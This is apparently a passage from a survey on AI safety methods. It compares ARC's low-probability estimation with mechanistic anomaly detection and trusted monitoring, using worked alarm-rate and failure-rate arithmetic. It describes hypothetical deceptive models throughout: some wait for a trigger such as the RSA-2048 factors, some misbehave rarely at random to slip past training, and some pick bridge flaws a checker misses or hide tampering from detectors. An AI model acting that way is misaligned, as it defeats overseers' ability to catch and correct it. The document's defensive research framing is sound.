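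Matolcsi also doubts that explanations could cover everything a language model might do, even when the input distribution is known exactly. He considers the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because a story could reach that ending in so many ways. This seems too strong for estimation in general, since the sampling methods of Yang and colleagues now estimate the probability of rare phrases in small models. But those methods don't explain why the phrases appear, so they don't resolve Matolcsi's doubts about explanations.

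According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only needs to be as good as what the model or its training process "knows". If training taught the assistant that A and B tend to occur together, that fact is somewhere in the weights, and a good explanation should include it. Otherwise, ARC says, the estimate doesn't need to include information the model lacks.

This reply has some force when a model plans to betray its developers, because the plan depends on what the model expects to see. But a model can recognise a signal without knowing how common it is. The model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 doesn't need to predict when somebody will find them.

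The reply does little to address accidents. Training doesn't particularly push a model to learn how often real users will trigger its rare faults, so an estimate that matches what the model has learned could be badly wrong. Matolcsi makes the same point about random misbehaviour. He adds that after a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what it would mean to know as much as the training process does about a response ending in "I want to kill you".

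By 2026, ARC had a better answer, which was that developers can learn about the inputs from samples as long as they analyse the model itself mechanistically. Its researcher accepts that the only way to find out how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice is to look at what they ask. He argues that this is safe because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimised nature in that way.

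Suppose a model fails when some property of the input is above 4, and the property follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, which is actually 0. The failure probability is about 3 in 100,000, so 10,000 samples will include no failures about 73% of the time. But we can use the same samples to estimate the average to within about 0.01, and therefore the failure probability to within about 4%.

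This works only if someone knows the shape of the distribution. In Matolcsi's example, nobody knows how the three properties are related, and two occurrences of each are too few to find out. The division between model and nature is also less clear when a model reads text that other AI systems wrote, because training has optimised those systems too. The ARC researcher thinks these problems have become manageable technical questions, but says ARC has spent very little time on them.

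### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its approach in 2025. *Competing with sampling* says that ARC previously had no particular standard for deciding whether its methods were good enough. ARC now judges an explanation by whether it helps an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

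ARC's conjecture that this is always possible is called the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network and x a random input. In its simplest form, the principle requires an estimator that takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network and satisfies

$$\big(\text{estimate} - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}[M(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² samples. For example, if there is enough time for 10,000 runs, the estimate must be within 1% of the output's standard deviation. The estimator receives an explanation of the network, which can be about as long as the list of weights. The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC hasn't formally defined this term, but it roughly means never assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen.

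In this form, the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore divides the input into a context and a random remainder, and requires estimates to be good on average across random contexts. There are usually too many contexts for the explanation to include every answer. A further version requires that an algorithm can produce the explanation by tracking the network as it trains, in about the time that training takes. ARC considers doubling the cost of training a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

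An explanation could help, for example, in estimating the average output of a circuit that reads 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. The average seems like it should be 0.5 but is 0.49. Detecting that difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and find the exact average.

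People don't need to understand the explanation. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and wants an algorithm to use them. The principle is very ambitious. It implies, for instance, that one could reason about two chess networks' strategies to estimate how often one beats the other, without having them play.

### Wide networks with random weights

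The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026; Wu and Hilton is by a different Wu, Gabriel). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The paper studies MLPs with random weights and inputs that follow a standard bell curve. Its method estimates the average output of one particular network from its weights, without running it on any input.

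It extends covariance propagation by tracking cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages and second-order cumulants are covariances, while higher orders describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve. The hard part is working out what happens when each neuron applies its activation function φ, such as changing negative values to zero. If the values Z before this step follow a joint bell curve, their covariances afterwards are

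$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i), \phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\, a_k^{(i)} a_k^{(j)}\, \mathrm{Cov}[Z_i, Z_j]^k,$$

where the numbers a<sub>k</sub> describe the shape of φ around each neuron's typical values. In a network 256 neurons wide, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/16. Its powers shrink quickly, to 1/256 and then 1/4,096, so the method can ignore most of the sum. A neuron's covariance with itself is around 1, and its powers don't shrink. The researchers therefore calculate the cases in which the same neuron appears more than once separately. Without this and one other correction, the method's error didn't shrink as the networks got wider.

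Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of width n and a fixed number of layers, the method can match sampling's accuracy about n times faster. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that the target error ε is fairly small, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². The experiments used networks of width 256 with more common activation functions. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

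To test the method on rare events, the researchers changed the last step of four-layer networks so that it returned 1 if a value was above 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was less than 30%, while that many sample runs would include no such events about 99% of the time. The method beat all the alternatives tested until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

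This is much more accurate than the estimates for small trained language models, which were often wrong by a factor of five or more. But random networks lack what makes trained networks dangerous, which is weights selected to recognise something like a date or a password. Their rare outputs come from chance combinations of many small effects. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make a few particular high-order cumulants very important, and the method would leave them out. A backdoor could be an extreme example of this.

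ARC wants to handle trained networks by giving the estimator "advice" about which of these cumulants to track, and updating that advice at every training step. In his 2025 talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton used backdoors to explain why advice is necessary, since an estimator can't always find a backdoor efficiently by itself. One idea is to describe a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights, then treat the weights as a typical result of that process. ARC doubts that this works as stated.

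In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained, but it hadn't finished the method. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, but the contest again uses random networks. An ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". The random-network result is therefore good evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone can find explanations of trained networks.

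### Would better estimates improve detection?

In the demolition example, moving from estimation to detection is easy because the detector can check whether A and B are active. It is harder with cumulants, which describe how neurons vary over all inputs. To use them for detection, someone would have to work out how much of the output on a single input each cumulant accounts for, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million different third-order cumulants.

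Christiano was already working on this kind of attribution in 2022, starting with backdoors in models where covariance propagation could accurately predict the variation. The matching sampling principle doesn't require such attribution, because an explanation can give the right probability of a demolition without separating honest recommendations from triggered ones.

The ARC researcher who calls anomaly detection optional thinks it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but he says he can't begin to describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC could. The main plan is to monitor training, turn the structure that training produces into advice, estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model to reduce that estimate. If this succeeded, it might remove a dangerous mechanism before release, leaving less for a detector to catch. So far, ARC's progress on estimation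 seems more likely to replace anomaly detection than to make it work.

Matolcsi is pessimistic about ARC's version of low-probability estimation and more hopeful about anomaly detection, which he thinks may produce some useful techniques even if it never solves the worst case. The experiments partly support him, since detectors that use no explanations already catch many planted backdoors. But sampling-based estimators have also produced useful results without explanations.

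### What the working methods give up

Quadratic logit decomposition is probably the method closest to ARC's idea. It applies the presumption of independence in a simple way, but it offers no way to revise the estimate when someone finds a reason why the parts are related. Importance sampling would give a good estimate of the probability of a demolition if its search found buildings with both A and B, but not if the only cause were a trigger that the search missed. An explanation of the weights might reveal that trigger without an input that contains it.

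Detectors based on activations or changes to the weights can't check whether A and B explain a recommendation, so they might flag the first honest recommendation to demolish and miss a triggered one.

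## How would the work be divided between the two?

A developer could use low-probability estimation to decide whether to release the engineering assistant, and mechanistic anomaly detection to decide whether to act on each suggestion it makes after release. The two methods need different information and give different kinds of result:

| | Low-probability estimation | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
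|---|---|---|
| When the developer uses it | Before release, and again for each new version | On every input while the model is in use, or on examples during training |
| What it requires | The model, an input distribution and a catastrophe detector | The model, a trusted set and a threshold |
| What it returns | One failure probability for the whole distribution | An anomaly score for each input |
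| What the developer can do with the result | Delay the release, retrain the model, or decide how much monitoring it needs | Block or review an output, shut the model down, retrain it, or discard a training example |
| What it costs | One calculation for each version and kind of failure, which may be large | A calculation for every request, plus the time people spend reviewing alarms |

The cost of an estimate varies greatly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes RareTrap, which can estimate from as few as 200 evaluations how likely a model is to consume extreme amounts of resources. The paper reports results for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. RareTrap draws its prompts from an artificial distribution built with a second language model. This makes it easy to compare models, but the result isn't the probability of the behaviour on real requests.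 ARC's plan to track a network's structure throughout training would be far more expensive, perhaps doubling the cost of training.

Detection takes more compute the more a model is used. At the speeds Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured for Gemma 2-2B, one H100 chip would take about 116 days to check 100 million requests with an activation-based detector, and about 38 years with functional attribution.

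An estimate doesn't prevent failures unless the developer acts on it, which is why Parulekar and Liu call their estimator "diagnostic rather than defensive". *Low Probability Estimation* distinguishes two ways to act on an estimate. The developer can treat it as a real probability, which requires a realistic input distribution. Or an attacker can search for any distribution on which the estimate is high, and the developer can then train the model to lower it. David Matolcsi, who wrote the post, finds the second use promising, especially with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But he worries that a realistic distribution is hard to describe, and that training might lower an unreliable estimate without making the model safer.

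A flag can stop a particular output, but the next step depends on whether people can judge that output. The Alignment Research Center notes that people may be unable to supervise the model properly on a flagged input, in which case retraining on it won't help. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that if people can confirm the input was anomalous, they keep it and treat any resemblance to it as a further warning sign. Flags can also be useful before release. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* proposes using them to find suspicious training signals, which a developer could investigate or discard.

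### Five kinds of failure

The table shows which method could catch each of five failures, assuming that the method itself works well.

| Failure | Low-probability estimation | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| A rare accident | Yes, if the input distribution includes its causes | Only if the accident involves unusual processing |
| A trigger known only to the model | Probably not | Possibly, once the trigger arrives |
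| Harm that the catastrophe detector can't see | No | Possibly, but a reviewer still has to recognise the harm |
| Harm done by the usual mechanism | Yes, if the catastrophe detector recognises it and the distribution includes it | No |
| A single act after which an alarm is too late | Yes, under the same conditions | Only if the act can wait for the check |

An example of a rare accident is the assistant mistaking metric tonnes for the smaller American tons and recommending a crane that is 9% too weak. It may do the rest of the calculation exactly as usual, so an anomaly detector would have little to detect. Estimation suits this case better because the mistake arises from ordinary requests, which a developer can sample.

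A run-time detector is better placed than a red team to catch a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 before misbehaving. The red team can't supply the factors in advance, but the detector will receive them when the model does.

Harm that the catastrophe detector can't detect is a more serious problem for estimation. If the assistant designs a bridge with a flaw too subtle for the detector to find, the estimate will be close to zero however often the assistant does this. An anomaly detector might flag the design because the assistant arrived at it in an unusual way, for example by working out which flaws a checker would miss. However, a reviewer who can't find the flaw either may still approve the bridge. And if the assistant also thought about the checker's weaknesses while producing the trusted examples, the anomaly detector will treat this as normal.

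The clearest case for using estimation is when an assistant causes harm through its usual mechanism. If someone asks for a ventilation system for an illegal weapons factory, the assistant may design it just as it would for a bakery. The trusted set already contains that kind of processing, so anomaly detection may not flag it.

For the last case, suppose the assistant controls a dam's floodgates. An estimate is available before anyone connects the assistant to the gates. A detector helps only if it finishes before the gates move and leaving them alone is safe. Even a detector that takes a tenth of a second is no use if a flood is coming and the operators have no other way to decide what to do.

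Both methods can fail at once. A model might wait for a trigger that its developers don't know about and then need only one act to cause a catastrophe. The estimate would be close to zero, and the alarm could come too late. Deceptive alignment might well take this form, so using both methods wouldn't guarantee protection against the failure that ARC worries about most.

A deceptive model could also misbehave at random, without needing a trigger. The Alignment Research Center notes that a model usually spends more time in use than in training, so it could misbehave with a small constant probability. If that probability were one in 10 million per input, the model would have about a 90% chance of getting through a million training examples without misbehaving, but would almost certainly misbehave at least once in 100 million requests. Estimation is well suited to this model because ordinary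 inputs are enough and nobody has to guess a trigger.

### Counting the alarms

Suppose the assistant receives 100 million requests and fails on one in a million, or 100 in total. An anomaly detector with a 90% detection rate catches 90 of these failures and misses 10. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about a million normal requests, so only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need about 42 years of full-time work to review them all.

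With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and the same detection rate, the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 112 is real. Reviewing the alarms takes about five months, which is manageable for a company, but the detector still misses 10 failures.

Now suppose the estimated failure rate is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction:

| True failure rate | Failures | Caught | Missed | Alarms for each real one, 1% false alarms | Alarms for each real one, 0.01% false alarms |
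|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,100,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 90 | 10 | 11,000 | 112 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 112 | 2 |

A developer who believes the first row would expect the detector to miss about 0.1 failures. If the second row is true, the detector will miss 10, even though it works exactly as promised. If the third is true, it will miss 1,000.

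At a 1% false-alarm rate, the developer couldn't detect the mistake from the number of alarms, which is about a million in every row. Even a random sample of 10,000 alarms would include only about one real failure if the second row is true. At a 0.01% rate, the developer could review every alarm and find about 90 failures where the estimate predicted one. The developer could then correct the estimate, but that would be too late if the failures are catastrophic.

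It is quite possible for an estimate to be wrong by a factor of 100. For example, if two checks pass on the same 1% of inputs, treating them as independent makes the estimated chance that both pass 100 times too low. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post on tail risk warns of this error for a model that runs several checks before deciding that RSA-2048 has really been factored.

The commenter also gives an example of the opposite error. A model might invent fake instructions for a biological weapon in a science-fiction story but never give real ones. An estimator that can't distinguish the two will greatly overestimate the probability of real ones. In its reply, ARC accepts the commenter's concerns and agrees that it isn't very likely that everything will work out as hoped, though it has other ideas if this approach fails.

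A developer can't answer any of these questions from a detector's AUROC. If the scores for failures and for normal behavior follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.995. Raising the threshold to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the detector then catches only 46 of the 100 failures. Catching 90 at that rate would require an AUROC of 0.9998, although both AUROCs look nearly perfect in a table of benchmark results.

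AUROC also doesn't measure what share of the alarms will be real. At a 1% false-alarm rate, nearly half of the first detector's alarms would be real if the assistant failed on one request in 100, but almost none would be if it failed on one in a million.

Running two detectors in sequence might reduce false alarms. If each catches 95% of failures and flags 1% of normal inputs, and their mistakes are independent, the pair would catch about 90% of failures and flag 0.01% of normal inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect functional attribution and activation-based detectors to make different mistakes, but have not measured how different. A harmless but novel plan could easily set off both. If the second detector repeated a tenth of the first one's false alarms, 100 million normal inputs would produce about 100,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

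Even a good detector does little to relax the standard that the assistant has to meet before release. Suppose the developer wants at most a 1% chance that any catastrophe gets past the safeguards in 100 million requests. Without a detector, the assistant's failure rate has to be below about one in 10 billion. With a detector that catches 90% of failures, it can be one in a billion. But if the estimated rate might be too low by a factor of 100, the developer needs an estimate of one in 100 billion even with the detector, so the uncertainty in the estimate matters more than the detector does.

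### Using one to improve the other

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that anomaly detection can strengthen the catastrophe detector. By default, this detector is a weaker model that examines the assistant's proposals, and a much cleverer assistant could choose a proposal whose harm the weaker model won't recognise. ARC says a proposal might look harmless because it is harmless, or because the assistant selected it to look that way. If an anomaly detector could distinguish these two reasons, the catastrophe detector could also count proposals selected to look harmless as failures. ARC could then use low-probability estimation to gauge how often the assistant makes such proposals.

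False alarms would also count as failures. If the combined detector wrongly flags one harmless proposal in 10,000, a perfectly honest assistant will have an estimated failure rate of at least one in 10,000. A deceptive assistant that gives itself away once in a billion requests will have almost exactly the same estimated rate. ARC says that catastrophe detectors in general can't separate deceptive models from harmless ones if mistaken flags are more common than a deceptive model's slips. A false-alarm rate that is tolerable at run time could therefore be far too high for estimating failure rates in advance.

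ARC's second idea is to use estimation to make up for a very poor tampering detector. In the vault scenario, nobody has examples of sophisticated tampering to train the system on. But the detector might catch a skilled robber, or the system itself, once in a trillion tries. If the developer can estimate the probability of detected tampering and train the system to reduce that probability, the system might learn to protect its cameras without seeing a sophisticated attack.

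Suppose the system tampers under one plan in 100, and the detector catches one case of tampering in a trillion. The probability of detected tampering is then one in 100 trillion. The detector is useless as a run-time alarm, but an estimator that could measure such a small probability could still be used to reduce it. Nothing published comes close to this on trained networks, where the rarest events that researchers have used to check their estimates have a probability of around one in a billion, 100,000 times higher.

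Training could also lower the estimate by making the system better at hiding its tampering. The probability of detected tampering is the probability of tampering multiplied by the chance of catching it. If the estimate falls to a hundredth of its former value, we can't tell from the estimate alone whether the system is tampering less often or hiding it better.

The two methods could also be combined to estimate the probability of a failure that raises no alarm. This is an inference from how they work, not a result from the literature. If A(x) is the anomaly score of an input and t is the threshold, the quantity is

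$$P_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x)) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ A(x) \le t\big).$$

In the example of 100 million requests, the joint probability that a request causes a failure and the detector misses it is one in 10 million, which gives the 10 missed failures. The developer could get the same number by multiplying the failure rate by the detector's miss rate, but the miss rate would have to come from a benchmark with planted backdoors. If the real failures are accidents that involve only ordinary processing, the detector may miss nearly all 100. Estimating the joint probability directly would reveal this. With importance sampling, the developer would search for inputs that cause a failure and also have a low anomaly score, which would test the detector as well as the model.

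The joint event is rarer than the failure, and scoring each input takes extra computation. An activation-based detector would add little, but functional attribution on Gemma 2-2B would take about nine days on one H100 for the 65,536 runs that Wu and Hilton allowed their estimators. The estimate would also miss any failure that the catastrophe detector can't detect or that the input distribution leaves out.

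### A weaker model that checks every output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumes in its example that the catastrophe detector takes too much compute to run on everything the assistant produces. A commenter on ARC's post questions this, arguing that if the detector is a weak model that reads an output once, it should take little enough compute to run every time. The developer could then block whatever it flags, an arrangement called trusted monitoring. The commenter thinks this would solve most, but not all, of the problems that ARC wants tail-risk estimates for.

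If the detector instead has to reason at length, question the assistant and do experiments, as ARC hopes, it may be too slow to run every time. But the estimator then has to predict the outcome of that whole process, and the commenter doubts that ARC's methods could do this. The detector reasons by choosing one word after another, and a good detector will raise many possible warnings before it dismisses them. It would be hard to show that such reasoning always ends with the conclusion that there is no catastrophe.

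ARC expects catastrophe detectors used in practice to combine neural networks with tools such as Python and the scientific literature. It thinks extending estimation from a single pass through a network to long reasoning will probably not be too much harder, because estimation for a single pass is already very hard and needs similar ideas. This isn't very reassuring, since ARC can't yet make these estimates for even a single pass through a trained network.

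ARC's better answer is that a monitor lets the developer retrain the model after it attempts something catastrophic, but doesn't produce a model that is unlikely to make the attempt. There may also be no safe action to fall back on when the monitor blocks an output, as with the floodgates. The commenter agrees that suppressing catastrophic behaviour in advance is very useful when there is no time to retrain the model during use.

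The commenter points out that estimation also needs a reliable catastrophe detector, because otherwise training against the estimate will exploit the detector's weaknesses. ARC agrees, but says that a one in a million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough. Suppose a deceptive assistant attempts a catastrophe on one request in a million. In 100 million requests, a monitor that weak would have only a one in 10,000 chance of stopping any of the 100 attempts. A good estimator, however, could find that the assistant has a one in a trillion chance per request of causing a catastrophe the detector recognises, and that an honest assistant has a lower chance. Estimation therefore has an advantage in principle, but realising it would require an estimator far better than any that exists, and a detector that wrongly flags fewer than one harmless output in a trillion.

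For most of the five failures, the objection is strong. A checker that reads outputs doesn't need to know why the assistant produced them, so it can catch a rare accident, a hidden trigger or harm done by the usual mechanism, provided the harm is visible. It also needs no trusted set or forecast of future inputs. However, a checker with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce a million false alarms, just as an anomaly detector with that rate would. Anomaly detection is mainly needed for harm that the checker can't recognise, and estimation is most needed when blocking an output is unsafe or comes too late. Existing benchmarks provide little evidence about either situation.

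In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi hopes that anomaly detection will be useful as part of a larger portfolio of safety methods. This makes sense because a detector that monitors a model's internal processing can add information that an output checker doesn't have, even if it misses many failures. The detector would be most useful if it and the output checker made different mistakes. This argument is weaker for a single act that can't wait, where an advance estimate might be the only warning. ARC puts estimation first mainly because it can't say how a detector based on explanations would work, whereas Matolcsi is judging which practical techniques the research might produce. Their positions therefore conflict less than they seem to.

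### What developers do before and after release

At least one developer, OpenAI, now estimates failure rates as part of its safety review. It takes past conversations, has a new model answer in place of the old one, and looks for bad behaviour in the new answers (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). The paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), cites an estimate of this kind in the public system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a safety document from March 2026.

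OpenAI tested the method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they could see any data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair test, and real conversations lack most of the clues that a model could use to recognise a test. But predicting the direction of a change is much easier than estimating a small probability accurately.

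The method has the same aim as low-probability estimation, but it counts failures in a sample. According to the paper, coverage then depends on simulating enough conversations and detecting misbehaviour in them with enough sensitivity. If one model had answered all 1.3 million conversations without a failure, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 2.3 in a million, or about 230 failures in 100 million requests. The paper cites Wu and Hilton, Jones and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues, whose methods are meant for rarer failures.

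OpenAI found that simulations based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, predicted real failure rates surprisingly well. Outside testers could therefore check a developer's estimates without access to private data, at least for failures common enough to appear in the sample.

OpenAI has also looked for unanticipated failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose misbehaviour from users' responses. This does part of an anomaly detector's job, because nobody has to list the failures in advance, but it relies on users' reactions instead of the model's internal processing. It can't prevent a single irreversible act, since the user reacts only afterwards. It will also tend to miss harm that users don't notice, such as the subtle flaw in the bridge.
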